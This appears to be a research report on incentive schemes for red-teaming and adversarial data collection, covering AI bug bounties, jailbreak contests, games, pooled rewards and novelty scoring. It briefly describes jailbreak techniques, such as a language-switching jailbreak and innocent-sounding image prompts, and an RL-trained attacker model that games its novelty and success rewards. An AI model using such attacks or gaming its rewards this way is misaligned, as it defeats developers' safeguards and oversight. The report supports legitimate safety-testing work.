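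The $50 award had the same problem as the fooling bonus, because people could mass-produce jailbreaks. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes and a full report takes three hours, jailbreaks pay $300 an hour, while a $500 report pays $167 an hour. At the end of the first day, the judges excluded jailbreaks from the $50 award, but a finder could still earn $500 by showing that a type of jailbreak worked across many harmful requests.

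McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. They don't give the number accepted, but the judges sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common problem was that a report showed one instance of a known failure instead of a pattern. The paper compares judging each report to a small peer review. According to AI Village's *Rubric*, one of the organisers' main worries had been getting more submissions than they could handle.

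The changing rules annoyed some people. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected single prompts, welcomed the $50 award, and was frustrated again when the judges excluded jailbreaks. After several discussions with them, the engineer won two $500 bounties and $1,000 for the greatest body of work, earning $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer wouldn't have persisted without both the small early payments and the stricter rule that followed. They recommend rewarding single failures, within limits. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that small awards can help people learn an unfamiliar task.

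Another difficulty was that participants didn't know that requests caught by WildGuard went back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. This setting was more permissive than even the judges had expected, and many reports reflected it. Judges also had difficulty deciding whether a reply was harmful when that depended on the user's intentions or local law.

Statistical evidence also takes time to collect. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley describes running out of time on a fourth open report because the prompts still needed counting and scoring.

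The best single submission shows what the rule could achieve. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer describes earning a first bounty with a jailbreak that switched between languages. The judges then began requiring submissions in English because they had trouble grading other languages. After talking to an organiser, Shea-Blymyer stopped attacking the filter and looked for uses that the model card should have ruled out.

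Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo for help with laws that didn't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and it invented their contents. Shea-Blymyer's first report had eight prompts. The judges replied that it was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 prompts, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more. The result was a warning in the model card that OLMo might give professional advice and wasn't a substitute for a qualified professional.

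That finding is more useful than another jailbreak, but the immediate fix was a sentence in a document. The organisers had deliberately written a sparse model card with ambitious claims, and other documentation, which participants hadn't seen, already ruled out legal advice. A company with a longer list of exclusions would have owed nothing for the same behaviour. Paying for changes to documentation therefore rewards people for finding gaps between what a model does and what its developer has disclosed, which may not be the model's worst failures.

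### Price lists and submission rules

A bounty programme can also pay different amounts for different kinds of flaw. Mozilla's 0din programme lists rewards of $100 for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, $500 to $1,000 for getting past its safeguards, $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which it runs code, and $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading material in what it reads or writes. The list covers models from several companies, with exceptions. For some of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the programme doesn't accept attacks that only get past safeguards on illicit substances.

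People can use the prices to decide where to look, but someone has to set the prices in advance. Within each category, a finder still has a reason to choose the easiest flaw that qualifies. Finders can reduce the risk of wasted work by first sending a short summary, and 0din promises to reply within three business days on whether the flaw is in scope.

Bounties at AI companies also have to control how people use the grader. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) say in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that Anthropic limited participants in a recent programme to one submission every five minutes. Participants, who were not told what a correct answer would contain, tried to get a model to answer harmful questions. Wrong submissions carried no penalty, but the limit would stop participants from learning the answer by rapid guessing.

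Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, since a criminal who acted on bad instructions would lose time. But a participant may already know the answer, perhaps from an earlier round, and would then face less risk than a real criminal. Letting participants submit wrong answers without penalty makes the task easier for everyone, so the test is less likely to overestimate the safeguards.

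### When the worst case is what matters

The strongest reason to pay for success is that testers who aren't trying hard can make a system look safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues make this point in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. In their hypothetical example, a developer wants to know how long an unskilled person would need to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. Experts write harmful requests, and the developer measures how quickly a red team gets useful answers to them.

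Suppose a criminal would spend up to 40 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and a determined tester could do it in 30. If the developer relied only on a bored tester who quit after ten hours, it would record no success and might wrongly conclude that the safeguards were strong enough.

Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and paying members of the public only for successful attacks. They would remove contractors who did much worse than the others. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the company or otherwise gain from the model's release, because that would give them a reason not to find problems.

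The reward also has to match the threat. If real users would lose their accounts for suspicious requests, testers shouldn't be able to ignore that risk. In the proposed test, the developer keeps testers' accounts open but adds a time penalty to their record whenever the system would have banned them. Testers can attempt the requests in any order and use any method a criminal could, including other people's published jailbreaks.

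Repetition does little damage here, because ten copies of the fastest attack give the same estimate as one. Ambiguous failures are also less of a problem, because the developer compares each answer with what the model would have given without safeguards. But the estimate depends on the experts' list of requests, and a bonus for success won't reveal a dangerous use they left out.

The bonus also doesn't guarantee that someone finds the fastest attack. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, when many more people will be looking for weaknesses. The developer they describe would also buy jailbreaks on black markets if the price fell below what an unskilled criminal might pay. Bounties have to compete with other buyers' offers, since a finder may refuse $500 for a jailbreak worth $5,000 elsewhere.

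The argument for strong incentives is persuasive when missing an attack could lead to large-scale harm, but the safety case is a worked example that doesn't compare forms of pay. The Redwood project showed that hired workers can miss the worst failures, but it didn't show that weak motivation was the reason. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates can raise false alarms that burden companies unnecessarily.

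### Games with and without money

Games offer points, competition and enjoyment in place of some or all of the pay. Fool Me Twice, a 2021 game, collected natural language inference examples from people playing against each other. The resulting dataset, FM2, is among those that Sung and colleagues found had become easier for models than for people.

*Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project, a game that attracted over 50,000 players in a few weeks. Players had up to two minutes to ask an AI model about a picture and find a question it answered wrongly. Each session had ten pictures, five of them simple. The researchers sometimes secretly told the model to answer questions about the simple pictures incorrectly. Players earned 20 points for each planted mistake they caught, but nothing for mistakes on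 the other five pictures, because the researchers could not check those automatically.

The scoring gives players a reason to judge answers carefully, because marking a correct answer as wrong ends the turn and, under simple assumptions, loses them the chance to catch a planted mistake. But the points don't reward hard questions. If the model will give a false answer anyway, an easy question makes the mistake easier to spot. Players needed some other reason to challenge the model, or had to believe that harder questions would score better.

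Yadav and colleagues used the planted mistakes to estimate how often players were right when they said the model was wrong, and kept questions for which this estimate was above 80%. But, as with bad answer keys, false reports make up a larger share of all reports when the model makes fewer real mistakes. Suppose players report 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. If half the answers about the simple pictures are wrong, 90% of the reports about them are right. If only a tenth of the answers about the other pictures are wrong, 50% of the reports about them are right. Yadav and colleagues assumed that the share of reports that were right was the same for both kinds of picture, which could let in many false reports.

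The game's organisers accepted that some of their data wouldn't be real failures. Training on the data still raised the small model's score on the project's own dataset from 0.147 to 0.477, and it improved that model's results on other tests and the results of two other models. The game doesn't show that people will do this work for free, because top players could win $150 in cash and the organisers promised cryptocurrency later. The organisers reported that players who were used to cryptocurrency preferred cash and tokens at first.

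### Does money crowd out other motives?

Santy and colleagues argue that requesters should rely more on people's interest in a task and use money sparingly. They fear a cycle in which pay weakens workers' interest, quality falls, and requesters respond by paying more and tightening control. Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who liked drawing.

That study only weakly supports the whole cycle. Its clearest result concerned free time after the rewards had stopped. A requester usually cares about the quality of work while people are still being paid, and the study found only a slight difference there.

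In the experiment, children who received an unexpected reward drew just as well as those who received none, and kept drawing afterwards. Santy and colleagues therefore suggest recognising contributors after the work is done. A requester could give a surprise bonus for an unusually good finding, but regular contributors would soon expect it.

Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce valuable material without pay. But these people choose their own subjects and communities, so pay isn't the only difference from crowdwork. Someone who enjoys correcting articles about trains may have no interest in writing 200 questions about paragraphs a requester picked.

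Santy and colleagues' best example of a game is the ESP Game from 2004, in which thousands of people produced millions of image labels for fun. It didn't last, and they say they know of no lasting effort to collect machine-learning data through games. They do cite lasting projects in other sciences, such as Zooniverse, where volunteers help with astronomy research.

Pay and enjoyment can also work together. Feyisetan and Simperl describe an earlier experiment in which paid workers labelled images through either a game-like interface or an ordinary one. The game produced 5,708 distinct labels and the ordinary version 111, and accuracy was almost 10% better with the game. Because both groups were paid, the experiment shows that paid workers respond to a more enjoyable task, but not whether they would have done better without the money. To find that out for adversarial data, a requester would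 have to run the same game with and without pay, then compare the number and variety of valid failures people found and how long they kept playing.

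## Which payment rules reward new kinds of failure?

A requester who wants new kinds of failure can make each payment depend on what people have already found. Most ways of doing this need a person or a program to decide whether two failures are alike. Workers then have a reason to make old failures look new.

### Separate budgets

The simplest rule sets aside a budget for each kind of failure. Workers earn a bonus b for each verified failure until the budget B for that kind runs out, so the requester buys at most B / b failures of any one kind. Suppose a requester has $3,000, pays $3 a failure and lists ten kinds. With a single budget, workers could earn all of it by submitting 1,000 date errors. With $300 for each kind, they can earn bonuses for only 100 date errors before they have to look for another kind of failure.

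Contests for finding flaws in blockchain software already divide their prize money in advance. HackenProof, which runs such contests, reserves 40% of the pool for critical flaws, 30% for high-severity ones and 15% for medium ones. This protects the money for each severity level, but the critical flaws could still all be of the same type.

To budget by kind of failure, the requester needs a list of kinds and someone to sort the failures. Once the budget for date errors is spent, a worker might present a date error as an arithmetic error. Within each kind, workers will still choose the easiest attack. The list also needs a budget for "other", which could be one of the most used categories, as it was a common label in Anthropic's red-team data.

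### A bonus that shrinks with repetition

The requester can also lower the bonus each time someone submits another failure of the same kind. The next one then earns

b × rᵏ

where b is the full bonus, k is the number of similar failures people have already submitted, and r is a number between 0 and 1. If b is $0.15 and r is 0.5, successive copies of a trick earn 15 cents, 7.5 cents, 3.75 cents and so on. The requester never pays more than 30 cents in bonuses for the whole kind.

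In the earlier example, a worker could earn $0.18 a minute in bonuses from a known trick or $0.02 from a new idea. After four copies, the trick's bonus falls to about $0.01 a minute, so the new idea pays more. But this works only if base pay doesn't depend on the number of questions. With base pay of $0.15 a question, the trick still pays $0.30 a minute after its bonus has shrunk to zero, while the new idea pays $0.12 including its bonus.

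The requester also has to decide whether the bonus for repeating a kind of failure shrinks separately for each worker or for everyone together. If it shrinks separately, 100 workers can each collect the full bonus for the same trick. If it shrinks for everyone, workers need to see the current bonus for each kind of failure, or they may spend an hour on a trick whose bonus others have already used up. The drawback of publishing the bonuses is that workers learn which tricks have worked.

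Some organisers apply the reduction afterwards. Nethermind runs contests in which AI agents look for vulnerabilities in code. A severe finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses one point for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4, and the agents that found it split the remaining points equally. Two finders get 7.5 points each and 13 finders get about 0.3 each. The order of submission doesn't affect the score, so there is no advantage in rushing, but the value of a finding is unknown until all the submissions are in.

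### Pay for added coverage

Counting copies treats two failures as either the same or different. Bansal and Weld's coverage score allows for degrees of similarity, and a requester could turn it into a payment rule. For a set of failures S, the score is

coverage(S) = Σ wᵢ × (similarity of input i to the nearest failure in S)

The sum runs over a sample of inputs that people are likely to send the model, and wᵢ is the weight of input i, such as the classifier's confidence. A worker who submits a new failure would earn a fixed rate for each point it adds to the score.

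Suppose the sample has 60 questions about dates and 40 that use negation, all with a weight of 1, and the requester pays $1 a point. The first date failure has a similarity of 0.7 to each date question and 0 to the others, so it earns $42. A reworded version with a similarity of 0.75 to the same questions earns $3. The first negation failure, with a similarity of 0.7 to each negation question, earns $28.

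Exact copies earn nothing under this rule, even from a second account, because the payments always add up to the coverage of the whole set. Workers also have no reason to hold a failure back. Bansal and Weld proved that the score has diminishing returns, so a failure never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. However, someone who independently finds the same failure a minute later may earn nothing.

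Workers could still exploit the similarity measure by writing something vague. A failure with a similarity of 0.5 to all 100 questions would earn $50 if it came first, more than either of the specific failures. It would leave only $12 for the date failure and $8 for the negation failure, even though those two reveal more about the model. A failure unlike anything in the sample earns nothing, however surprising it is, so the rule is better at filling known gaps than at finding unknown ones.

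Researchers who design markets for training data have looked for rules that don't depend on who came first. One option is to pay for each item according to how much value the whole set would lose without it. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar point out in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) that two sellers with identical data would then both earn zero, because the buyer would lose nothing by dropping either one.

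The Shapley value, a standard way to divide money in game theory, avoids this. It pays for each item the average of what that item adds across every possible order of arrival. Each of two identical items comes first half the time, so each seller gets half the money. But if one seller lists the same data twice, that seller gets two-thirds and the other gets a third. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with two parties who pooled data for recognising digits. As one party made more copies of its data, its share rose and the honest party's share fell.

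Agarwal and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that grows exponentially with an item's similarity to the others. Suppose it halves the pay for an item for every other identical item on offer. Two honest sellers who happen to have the same data then get a quarter of the money each, and a seller who adds a copy gets only a sixth in total. Copying no longer pays, but the honest sellers lose half their income. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) offers a rule of thumb that other formulas tend to resist copying better when they put more weight on what an item adds to medium-sized and large sets.

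Some theoretical work supports paying by added value. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2016) modelled people who contribute to several projects, as on an online question-and-answer forum. When people earned roughly in proportion to what they added to each project, the total value in natural cases was almost 95% of the maximum possible.

### Pay for the effect on the trained model

If the examples are for training, the requester can measure whether each one improves the model, without asking whether it resembles the others. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, proposed paying for each data point in proportion to its influence:

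influence = (test error without the data point) − (test error with it)

At a rate of $500 per unit of error reduction, a data point that lowers the error from 0.500 to 0.498 earns $1. Richardson and colleagues showed that contributors who expect everyone else to be honest do best by being honest too. The requester can also plan the budget, because pricing each data point as it arrives makes the payments add up to the total improvement times the rate.

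Retraining a model without each example in turn takes too long for most purposes, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. The requester also needs a separate test set, and payment depends on what it contains. If it contains no double negatives, examples that teach the model to handle them may earn nothing. In the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, models trained on adversarial questions often did worse on outside datasets than models trained on standard questions, so a test set of ordinary questions could make many adversarial examples look worthless.

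Influence can also undervalue examples that help only as a group. If a model needs 200 double negatives to learn the pattern, removing any one of them barely affects what it learns, so the payment for each may be close to zero.

When pay depends on how much a contribution influences the model, early contributors earn much more than later ones. Richardson and colleagues started their model with Q random data points and estimated that the influence of a contribution arriving after x others is proportional to 1 / (Q + x)³. If Q is 100, then for data of the same quality, someone who arrives after 100 others earns an eighth as much as the first contributor, and someone who arrives after 900 others earns a thousandth. The researchers wanted people to contribute early, but the rule could discourage people from searching further once the easy improvements are gone. Their theory and tests cover only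 linear regression, a much simpler method than a language model.

Later work has found that contributors can manipulate this kind of pay. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to real data could raise a contributor's pay, in some tests to more than six times the original amount. One reason is that many of these methods tend to score unusual data points as more influential. That is a problem for requesters who want novel examples, because an example can be unusual without being useful. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) also found ways to tamper with influence scores, in tests on simple classifiers.

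The organisation that pays can shift the scores too. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) studied proposals to pay authors according to how much their books influence a model's output. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as eligible for payment. Further training on those 15 books lowered the authors' share of the money by 9.1% under one scoring method. When the researchers also made the model partly unlearn the other five books, the authors' share fell by 62.5%, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next word in the authors' text also fell, from 68% to 48%. Even so, a worker paid by influence has to trust that the requester won't change the model in ways that happen to lower the payments.

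### A fixed sum for each kind

A pooled bounty sets aside a fixed sum V for each kind of failure and splits it equally among the people who find that kind. To see which kind people would look for, suppose 100 equally skilled workers each make one attempt at either an easy kind, with a 60% chance of success, or a hard kind, with a 20% chance.

If every success earned the same bonus, each worker would expect to earn three times as much from looking for the easy kind of failure, so all 100 would choose it. With a bonus of $33.33, the requester would spend about $2,000 on 60 failures of that kind and learn nothing about the other.

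Now suppose the requester offers $1,000 for each kind. If n workers try a kind and each succeeds with chance p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The requester pays out V unless that happens, so the expected payout is V(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). The workers are equally skilled, so each can expect the same share of it:

expected pay = V(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

With 50 workers looking for each kind, both kinds are almost certain to be found, and each worker expects to earn about $20 ($1,000 / 50). A worker who switched would join a group of 51 and expect slightly less. The workers therefore split about evenly, even though one kind is three times as easy to find. The requester spends the same $2,000 as before and gets both kinds.

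An even split draws too few workers to the hard kind of failure when that kind is very hard to find. Suppose a worker who tries it has a 1% chance of success. If all 100 workers try the easy kind, each expects $10. A worker who switches to the hard kind also expects $10, which is 1% of $1,000, but if two workers switch, each expects only $9.95. So at most one person tries the hard kind, and the requester has at best a 1% chance of learning about it. To attract more people, the requester has to offer more for the hard kind or less for the easy one.

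| Chance of success at the hard kind | Payment for the easy and hard kinds | Workers on the easy and hard kinds | Chance that someone finds the hard kind | Average pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $33.33 for every success | 100 and 0 | 0% | $20 |
| 20% | Shared sums of $1,000 each | 50 and 50 | Over 99.9% | $20 |
| 1% | Shared sums of $1,000 each | 99 or 100, and at most 1 | At most 1% | About $10 |
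| 1% | Shared sums of $1,000 and $2,000 | 60 and 40 | 33% | About $17 |
| 1% | Shared sums of $40 and $1,000 | 6 and 94 | 61% | About $6.50 |

The last row shows the best division of 100 workers if the requester values both kinds of failure equally. Six people are enough to find the easy kind 99.6% of the time, so the other 94 should look for the hard kind. To get this split, the requester has to pay 25 times as much for the hard kind, even though it is worth no more to the requester. The row also depends on people being willing to work for an average of $6.50.

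Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in science, where researchers choose projects partly for the credit. In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (2011), Kleinberg and Oren showed that dividing a project's credit among those who succeed can leave the research community less productive than it could be. Giving some projects credit out of proportion to their importance can correct this. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarizes their finding: research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure someone solves them.

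The loss from equal sharing has a limit. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a report for a university course, restates Kleinberg and Oren's result that, with n identical researchers, the best division of effort produces at most 2 − 1/n times as much value as the division they settle on. For 100 workers, that is 1.99 times. In the 1% case above, workers find about 1.01 kinds of failure on average with equal sums and 1.61 with the best division, or 1.6 times as many. If every successful researcher gets full credit instead of a share, there is no such limit, because everyone can end up on the same project.

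Shared rewards look less effective in a model of group forecasting. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, simulated a large population predicting a yes-or-no outcome that depended on up to 10,000 factors. Each person looked at one factor and voted accordingly, and people gradually copied those who earned more. When each correct vote earned a fixed reward, almost everyone ended up watching the single most important factor. When correct voters shared a fixed sum, people spread out, but almost entirely over the most important 10% of factors.

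Mann and Helbing proposed instead rewarding a correct vote only if fewer than half of the others were also correct. People then spread over all the factors in proportion to their importance, and the group's accuracy came close to 100%, compared with about 65% under sharing. The comparison with model failures is loose, because workers looking for failures don't vote on a single outcome. A strict limit on the number of paid finders could also leave people with nothing. If a requester paid only for kinds of failure that fewer than five people found, the 100 workers in the 20% example would almost certainly earn nothing, because about 30 would find one kind and about ten would find the other.

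Setting shared sums well requires knowing how hard each kind of failure is to find, which requesters usually don't know. They can start low and raise any sum that nobody has claimed. This could tempt finders to wait for a higher sum, although someone else might claim it first.

Sharing also gives people a reason to pretend to be several people. If two workers find the same failure, each gets half, but one who submits it again under a second name gets two-thirds. Code4rena's *Awarding* describes a formula meant to prevent this in the company's contests for finding flaws in blockchain software. For a severe flaw with n finders, each gets

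10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

points, and the points determine each person's share of the prize money. A lone finder who submits twice gets 8.5 points in total instead of 10.

The formula still rewards adding a false identity when someone else has found the flaw. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) shows this for an older version that used 0.9, and notes that the change to 0.85 nearly halved the largest possible gain. With 0.85, two honest finders get 4.25 points each. If one of them adds a false identity, that person's total rises to 4.82 and the other's falls to 2.41. The cheater loses 1.5 points if nobody else has found the flaw, so cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of one other finder is above about 73%. Judges remove much of that risk if they announce duplicates while the contest is still running.

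### Novelty on the surface

Attacks can look new without being new, as OpenAI's researchers found when they trained one language model to attack another. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. An attacker rewarded only for getting harmful replies succeeded 96% of the time but produced almost the same attack again and again. Its diversity score was 0.02, compared with 0.24 for an attacker that had no such training and almost never succeeded.

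The researchers then had the attacker make a series of attempts and rewarded each new one for being different from those before it:

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attack)

A program calculated the similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The attacker could raise its novelty score by adding arbitrary text to an attack, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

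Changing the subject also made old attacks look new. One attack asked for a satirical opinion piece about running over protesters, and another used the same tactic with a different group of victims. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of the embedding that described the attack's goal and compared only the rest, which they treated as its style. Rewarding differences in style raised the average style score from 0.38 to 0.48, while the success rate fell from 86% to 79%. Results varied considerably between training runs, so these differences are uncertain.

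Scores like these can still mislead. An attacker trained with an earlier method scored 0.21 for style, four times as high as the one rewarded only for success, but the researchers found its attacks fairly uniform when they read them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) says there is no standard way to measure variety in wording and recommends a combination of scores, including how far a program can compress the text, since repetitive text compresses further. Such scores should expose workers who reuse a template, but they would miss questions that look different and expose the same weakness.

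Beutel and colleagues also multiplied the rewards for success, novelty and length, which they found was the most effective way to keep the attacker from giving up on any one goal. A requester could combine rewards for people in the same way. Suppose each submission gets two scores from 0 to 1, one from validators for validity and one from a program for novelty. The requester could pay $1 times each score and add the two amounts, or pay $2 times the product of the scores.

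| Submission | Validity | Novelty | Pay if added | Pay if multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real and fairly new failure | 1 | 0.4 | $1.40 | $0.80 |
| A copy of a known trick | 1 | 0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| A bizarre question with no answer | 0 | 1 | $1.00 | $0 |

If the real failure takes two minutes to find and the bizarre question takes half a minute to write, adding the scores pays $0.70 a minute for the real failure and $2.00 a minute for the bizarre question. Multiplying the scores pays $0.40 a minute for the real failure and nothing for the bizarre question, because its validity score is zero.

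The rule still depends on accurate validators. If they wrongly approve one bizarre question in ten, such questions earn an average of $0.20 each, or $0.40 a minute, as much as honest work. Multiplying by validity also doesn't correct inflated novelty scores for valid attacks. If a worker pads out a trick that works, its validity is 1 and the program may give it a high novelty score, so the length penalty was also necessary.

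The OpenAI experiment may illustrate the problem with adding scores. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores, one for producing any harmful text and one for achieving the specific goal they had set. The attacker often ended up optimizing mostly for the first. Averaging allows this, but they didn't test whether multiplying the scores would have prevented it.

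### Who decides what counts as a kind

How failures are divided into kinds can determine who gets most of the money. Suppose the requester offers $1,000 for each kind of failure. If "errors with dates" is one kind, a person who finds errors with years and another who finds errors with weekdays share $1,000. If years and weekdays are separate kinds, each person gets $1,000. Finders therefore want narrow kinds, and the requester has a financial reason to prefer broad ones.

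Software contests have rules for deciding when two findings are duplicates. CodeHawks treats them as duplicates if they have the same root cause. Code4rena does so if they identify the same functional vulnerability, even if the finders disagree about how serious it is or how an attacker would use it. A judge can give 25%, 50% or 75% of the usual credit to a report that misses the most serious consequence.

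Two reports about a program usually describe the same flaw if one repair fixes both. This test is harder to apply to a language model, which has no faulty line of code. When a model fails on "From what year did the lamp run with nobody living there?", the cause might be the date, the implied absence of a keeper, or the wording. Even the experts who labelled Adversarial NLI sometimes disagreed about broad categories, and payment disputes would often depend on much finer distinctions.

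A requester could test whether two workers found the same kind of failure by training a copy of the model on one worker's examples and checking whether it then handles the other's. Attenberg and colleagues did something similar to find out whether the errors from Beat the Machine had a pattern. This test would be too expensive to run for every dispute, and the result might change with the next model. In most cases, the requester needs a written definition, examples of what counts as a duplicate, and a judge who doesn't save money by ruling that a failure is a duplicate.

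### Uneven incomes

All of these rules make a worker's income depend on what other workers do. In the example with two $1,000 sums and success chances of 60% and 20%, each worker earns about $20 on average. On the easy kind, about 30 of the 50 workers succeed and get $33 each. On the hard kind, about ten succeed and get $100 each, while the other 40 earn nothing. With the $2,000 sum for the 1% kind, each of the 40 workers who try it has a 99% chance of earning nothing.

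Duplicates can make the gap even wider. In one of Code4rena's sample calculations, two equally severe flaws share a $5,000 pool. One person finds the first flaw and gets about $4,799. Nineteen people find the second and get between $4 and $22 each, partly because some receive only partial credit. Any of the nineteen might have done work as skilled as that of the person who found the first flaw.

People who can't afford that risk will choose the easy kinds or leave. In Carmon and colleagues' model, researchers who avoid projects with a low chance of success can make outcomes far worse for the whole community. The requester would then have to raise the sum for a hard kind well above the figure in the table, or also pay people for their time, as OpenAI did alongside its pooled bounties. If each attempt took an hour, base pay of $15 an hour for the 40 people on the 1% kind would add $600 to the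 average bounty cost of about $660. The requester would be paying mostly for unsuccessful searches, but these have some value, because 40 competent people failing to find a weakness is evidence that it is hard to find.

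## How well have attempts to buy diversity worked?

Few requesters have tried paying for diversity when they hire people to find model failures. In the closest tests, people earned money for new answers in other kinds of crowdwork, or points for variety in a game or contest. Other projects restricted what people could write and paid them as usual.

### Paying more for a new answer

Lasecki, Homan and Bigham (2018), in *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd*, changed the price of a new answer and counted the new answers people gave. Mechanical Turk workers described five vague photographs. For each photo, a worker could propose a description, vote for an existing one, or abstain for 2 cents. Workers who proposed or voted were paid only if their chosen description finished with the most votes. They could see earlier descriptions but not their vote counts.

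| Pay for the winning proposal | Pay for a vote for the winner | Workers | Proposals for all five photographs | Proposals as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.04 | 20 | 39 | 39% |
| $0.12 | $0.05 | 33 | 41 | 25% |
| $0.08 | $0.08 | 20 | 13 | 13% |
| $0.05 | $0.12 | 10 | 13 | 27% |
| $0.04 | $0.20 | 18 | 13 | 14% |

The two groups of 20 workers are the easiest to compare. When a winning proposal paid five times as much as a winning vote, workers proposed three times as many descriptions as when both paid the same. Paying more for votes than for proposals didn't reduce the number of proposals any further. Nobody can vote until someone has proposed a description, so at least five of the 13 proposals were unavoidable. That also makes the share look high in the group of ten.

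Collecting more answers doesn't always make them more varied. Workers described one photograph of a gated staircase nine times, and their proposals included "gate", "METAL GATE" and "Fenced steps". The bonus went to a description that sounded well informed but mistook the Colosseum for an ancient aqueduct.

Some workers also voted more than once by pressing the browser's back button, perhaps by accident. In the group with the highest pay for votes, 76 decisions to vote produced 124 votes. The experiment shows that pay can move people between finding answers and judging them. Workers were not trying to beat a model, so it provides little evidence about whether the extra answers would have exposed new failures.

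### Points for using a suggested phrase

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which players wrote yes-or-no questions to fool a RoBERTa model. For each question, players saw a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,875 and one of 33 phrases meant to call for a particular kind of reasoning. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese".

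Players earned 3 points if the model answered correctly and 5 if it was wrong. When the model was wrong, they also earned 4 points for using the suggested topic and 4 for using the suggested phrase. Mechanical Turk workers received $4.40 for every 300 points, or about 1.5 cents a point. A player who fooled the model 30% of the time would average 6 points a question using both suggestions, compared with 3.6 using neither.

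About 86% of the questions in the final dataset used the suggested reasoning phrase, and no single kind of reasoning accounted for more than 20%. The game therefore gave its designers a good deal of control over what people wrote about. But no group saw the suggestions without being offered points for using them, so the effect of the points alone is unknown. Many players might have used the suggestions without points, because a suggestion gives them somewhere to start.

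Valid questions were expensive to collect. Talmor and colleagues kept only 14,343 of the 144,682 questions that players wrote. They report an average cost of $0.17 per question. If that average covers every question written, each question they kept cost about $1.70.

The penalty for a wrong answer key was also weak, since a player lost only 2 points if validators settled on a different answer. Unless the game also took back the original 13 points, a player who used both suggestions and falsely reported that the model was wrong could gain a net 11 points, compared with 3 for an honest report.

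Changes to the feedback affected what players wrote, even without a new bonus. After the researchers added a chart of each player's recent success, the average fooling rate rose from 26.8% to 35%. They later began notifying players about rejected questions and introduced a 3-point penalty for them. Agreement between players and validators rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier. One strong model's accuracy on them rose from 66% to almost 70%, apparently because players avoided questions that might divide the validators.

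The opposite happened when the researchers retrained the target model, RoBERTa. Over five retrainings, stronger models' accuracy on players' new questions fell from 74% to 66%. These are all before-and-after comparisons, so the players' growing experience could explain part of each change.

### A score for creativity

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that rewarded variety directly. Participants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. For example, "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody image. Five validators checked each submission, and a participant earned 0.2 points for each validator who rated the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The prizes were a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop.

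The organisers multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score and told participants what kinds of variety would count.

| What counted as creative | Amount added to the multiplier | Participants who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of prompts were near-copies | 0.5 | 12 |
| Prompts differed unusually widely in meaning | 0.1 | 6 |
| Rewritten prompts, which described the harm openly, differed unusually widely | 0.1 | 3 |
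| Many kinds of attack | 0.05 | 8 |
| Many kinds of harm | 0.05 | 15 |
| Many targeted groups | 0.05 | 15 |

Almost 60% of the available credit was for avoiding near-copies. Only the 25 participants with at least five different prompts could earn it, and fewer than half of them did.

Participants could earn some of the other credit without finding anything new. The organisers used participants' own labels to count the kinds of attack and harm, so someone could raise their score by selecting more labels. They also compared each person's prompts only with that person's other prompts, so several people could earn full credit for the same tricks.

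Volume still mattered more than creativity. If the amounts in the table add to a base of 1, the highest possible multiplier is 1.85. A participant with 100 points and no creativity credit would then beat one with 50 points and full credit. One person submitted about 37% of the 1,518 entries.

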